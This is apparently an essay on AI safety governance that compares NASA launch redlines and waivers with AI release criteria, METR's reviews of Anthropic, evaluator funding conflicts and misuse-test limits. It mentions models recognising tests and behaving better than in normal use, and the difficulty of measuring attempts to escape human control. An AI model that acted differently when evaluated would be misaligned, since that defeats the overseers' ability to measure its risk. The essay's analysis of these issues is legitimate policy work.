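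Publishing can still change what a company does. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but published the update in May, long after the company had released the model in question.

The redactions limit how much anyone else can learn. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

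Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop a release, and METR does little to constrain what Anthropic does. But it is a useful check on Anthropic's claims, since it has publicly disagreed with the company at least twice in 2026 despite their close relationship.

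Paying an evaluator creates another conflict of interest. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture to assess it, even though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors.

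### Where rockets and models differ

Unlike a pressure sensor, which measures the same quantity on every launch, a misuse test gives a success rate that depends on who is attacking and what software surrounds the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A 2 percent limit on the success rate therefore means little unless the company also specifies the attackers' skill, time and tools.

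Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies make claims precise enough to check. The lack of an agreed measurement is a strong objection to copying NASA's redlines but a weaker one to copying its procedures, because people can record the reason for a judgement, name who made it and set an expiry date even when they have no number.

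Models may also recognise a test and behave better than they would in normal use, whereas measuring a hydrogen leak doesn't change its rate. Apollo Research lists this awareness as one reason testing a finished model isn't enough. If it affected the example, the true rate in use could be above 2.8 percent, and even 2,000 attempts would not reveal it. The company would have to compare the test results with what its monitors found after release.

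Unlike a rocket launch, an AI release can be gradual, which helps limit exceptions. A company can give a model to a few hundred vetted users, watch what happens and withdraw it if needed. A waiver can be just as narrow. For example, the company might offer the 2.8 percent model only to customers whose identity it has checked, until engineers have improved the safeguards.

But a company can use a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, scored 50.3 percent. Criteria that apply only at release would never cover a model that a company uses but never releases, so companies also need conditions for internal use.

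Competition is the hardest difference to deal with. NASA's managers were under deadline pressure, but when they postponed a Shuttle launch, no rival flew a more dangerous Shuttle instead. An AI company that adopts all these safeguards alone may fall behind one that adopts none. It can tolerate some delay, though. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of 2026. Shared rules would also spread the burden across companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions one attempt, a White House accord under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The 30-day notice period would be another, since every developer covered by the law would have to wait.

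### When the limit itself is wrong

An expiring waiver would not have helped Apollo 12, whose launch team needed no waiver because it followed the lightning rule. People can also learn to ignore a bad rule that is left in place, as happened with NASA's ban on debris from the Shuttle's fuel tank.

The 2 percent limit in the example is also a bad one because it gives every successful attempt the same weight. Suppose that 13 of the 14 successful attempts produced instructions for picking locks and one produced a usable method for making a pathogen more infectious. Engineers could block four of the lock-picking requests to bring the count down to 10, and the company could then release the model without a waiver, even though it would still produce the pathogen method.

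So the limits need regular review at times when no model's release depends on the result, and the review should look for limits that are too loose as well as too strict. OpenAI's promised yearly assessment would be a natural time to do this.

For the pathogen requests, the company might set a separate limit of zero successes. But if all 500 attempts failed, the company could be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate was below about 0.6 percent, or one in 167 attempts. A patient attacker could make 167 attempts in an afternoon, so the company would need far more testing, or a second safeguard that didn't depend on the first.
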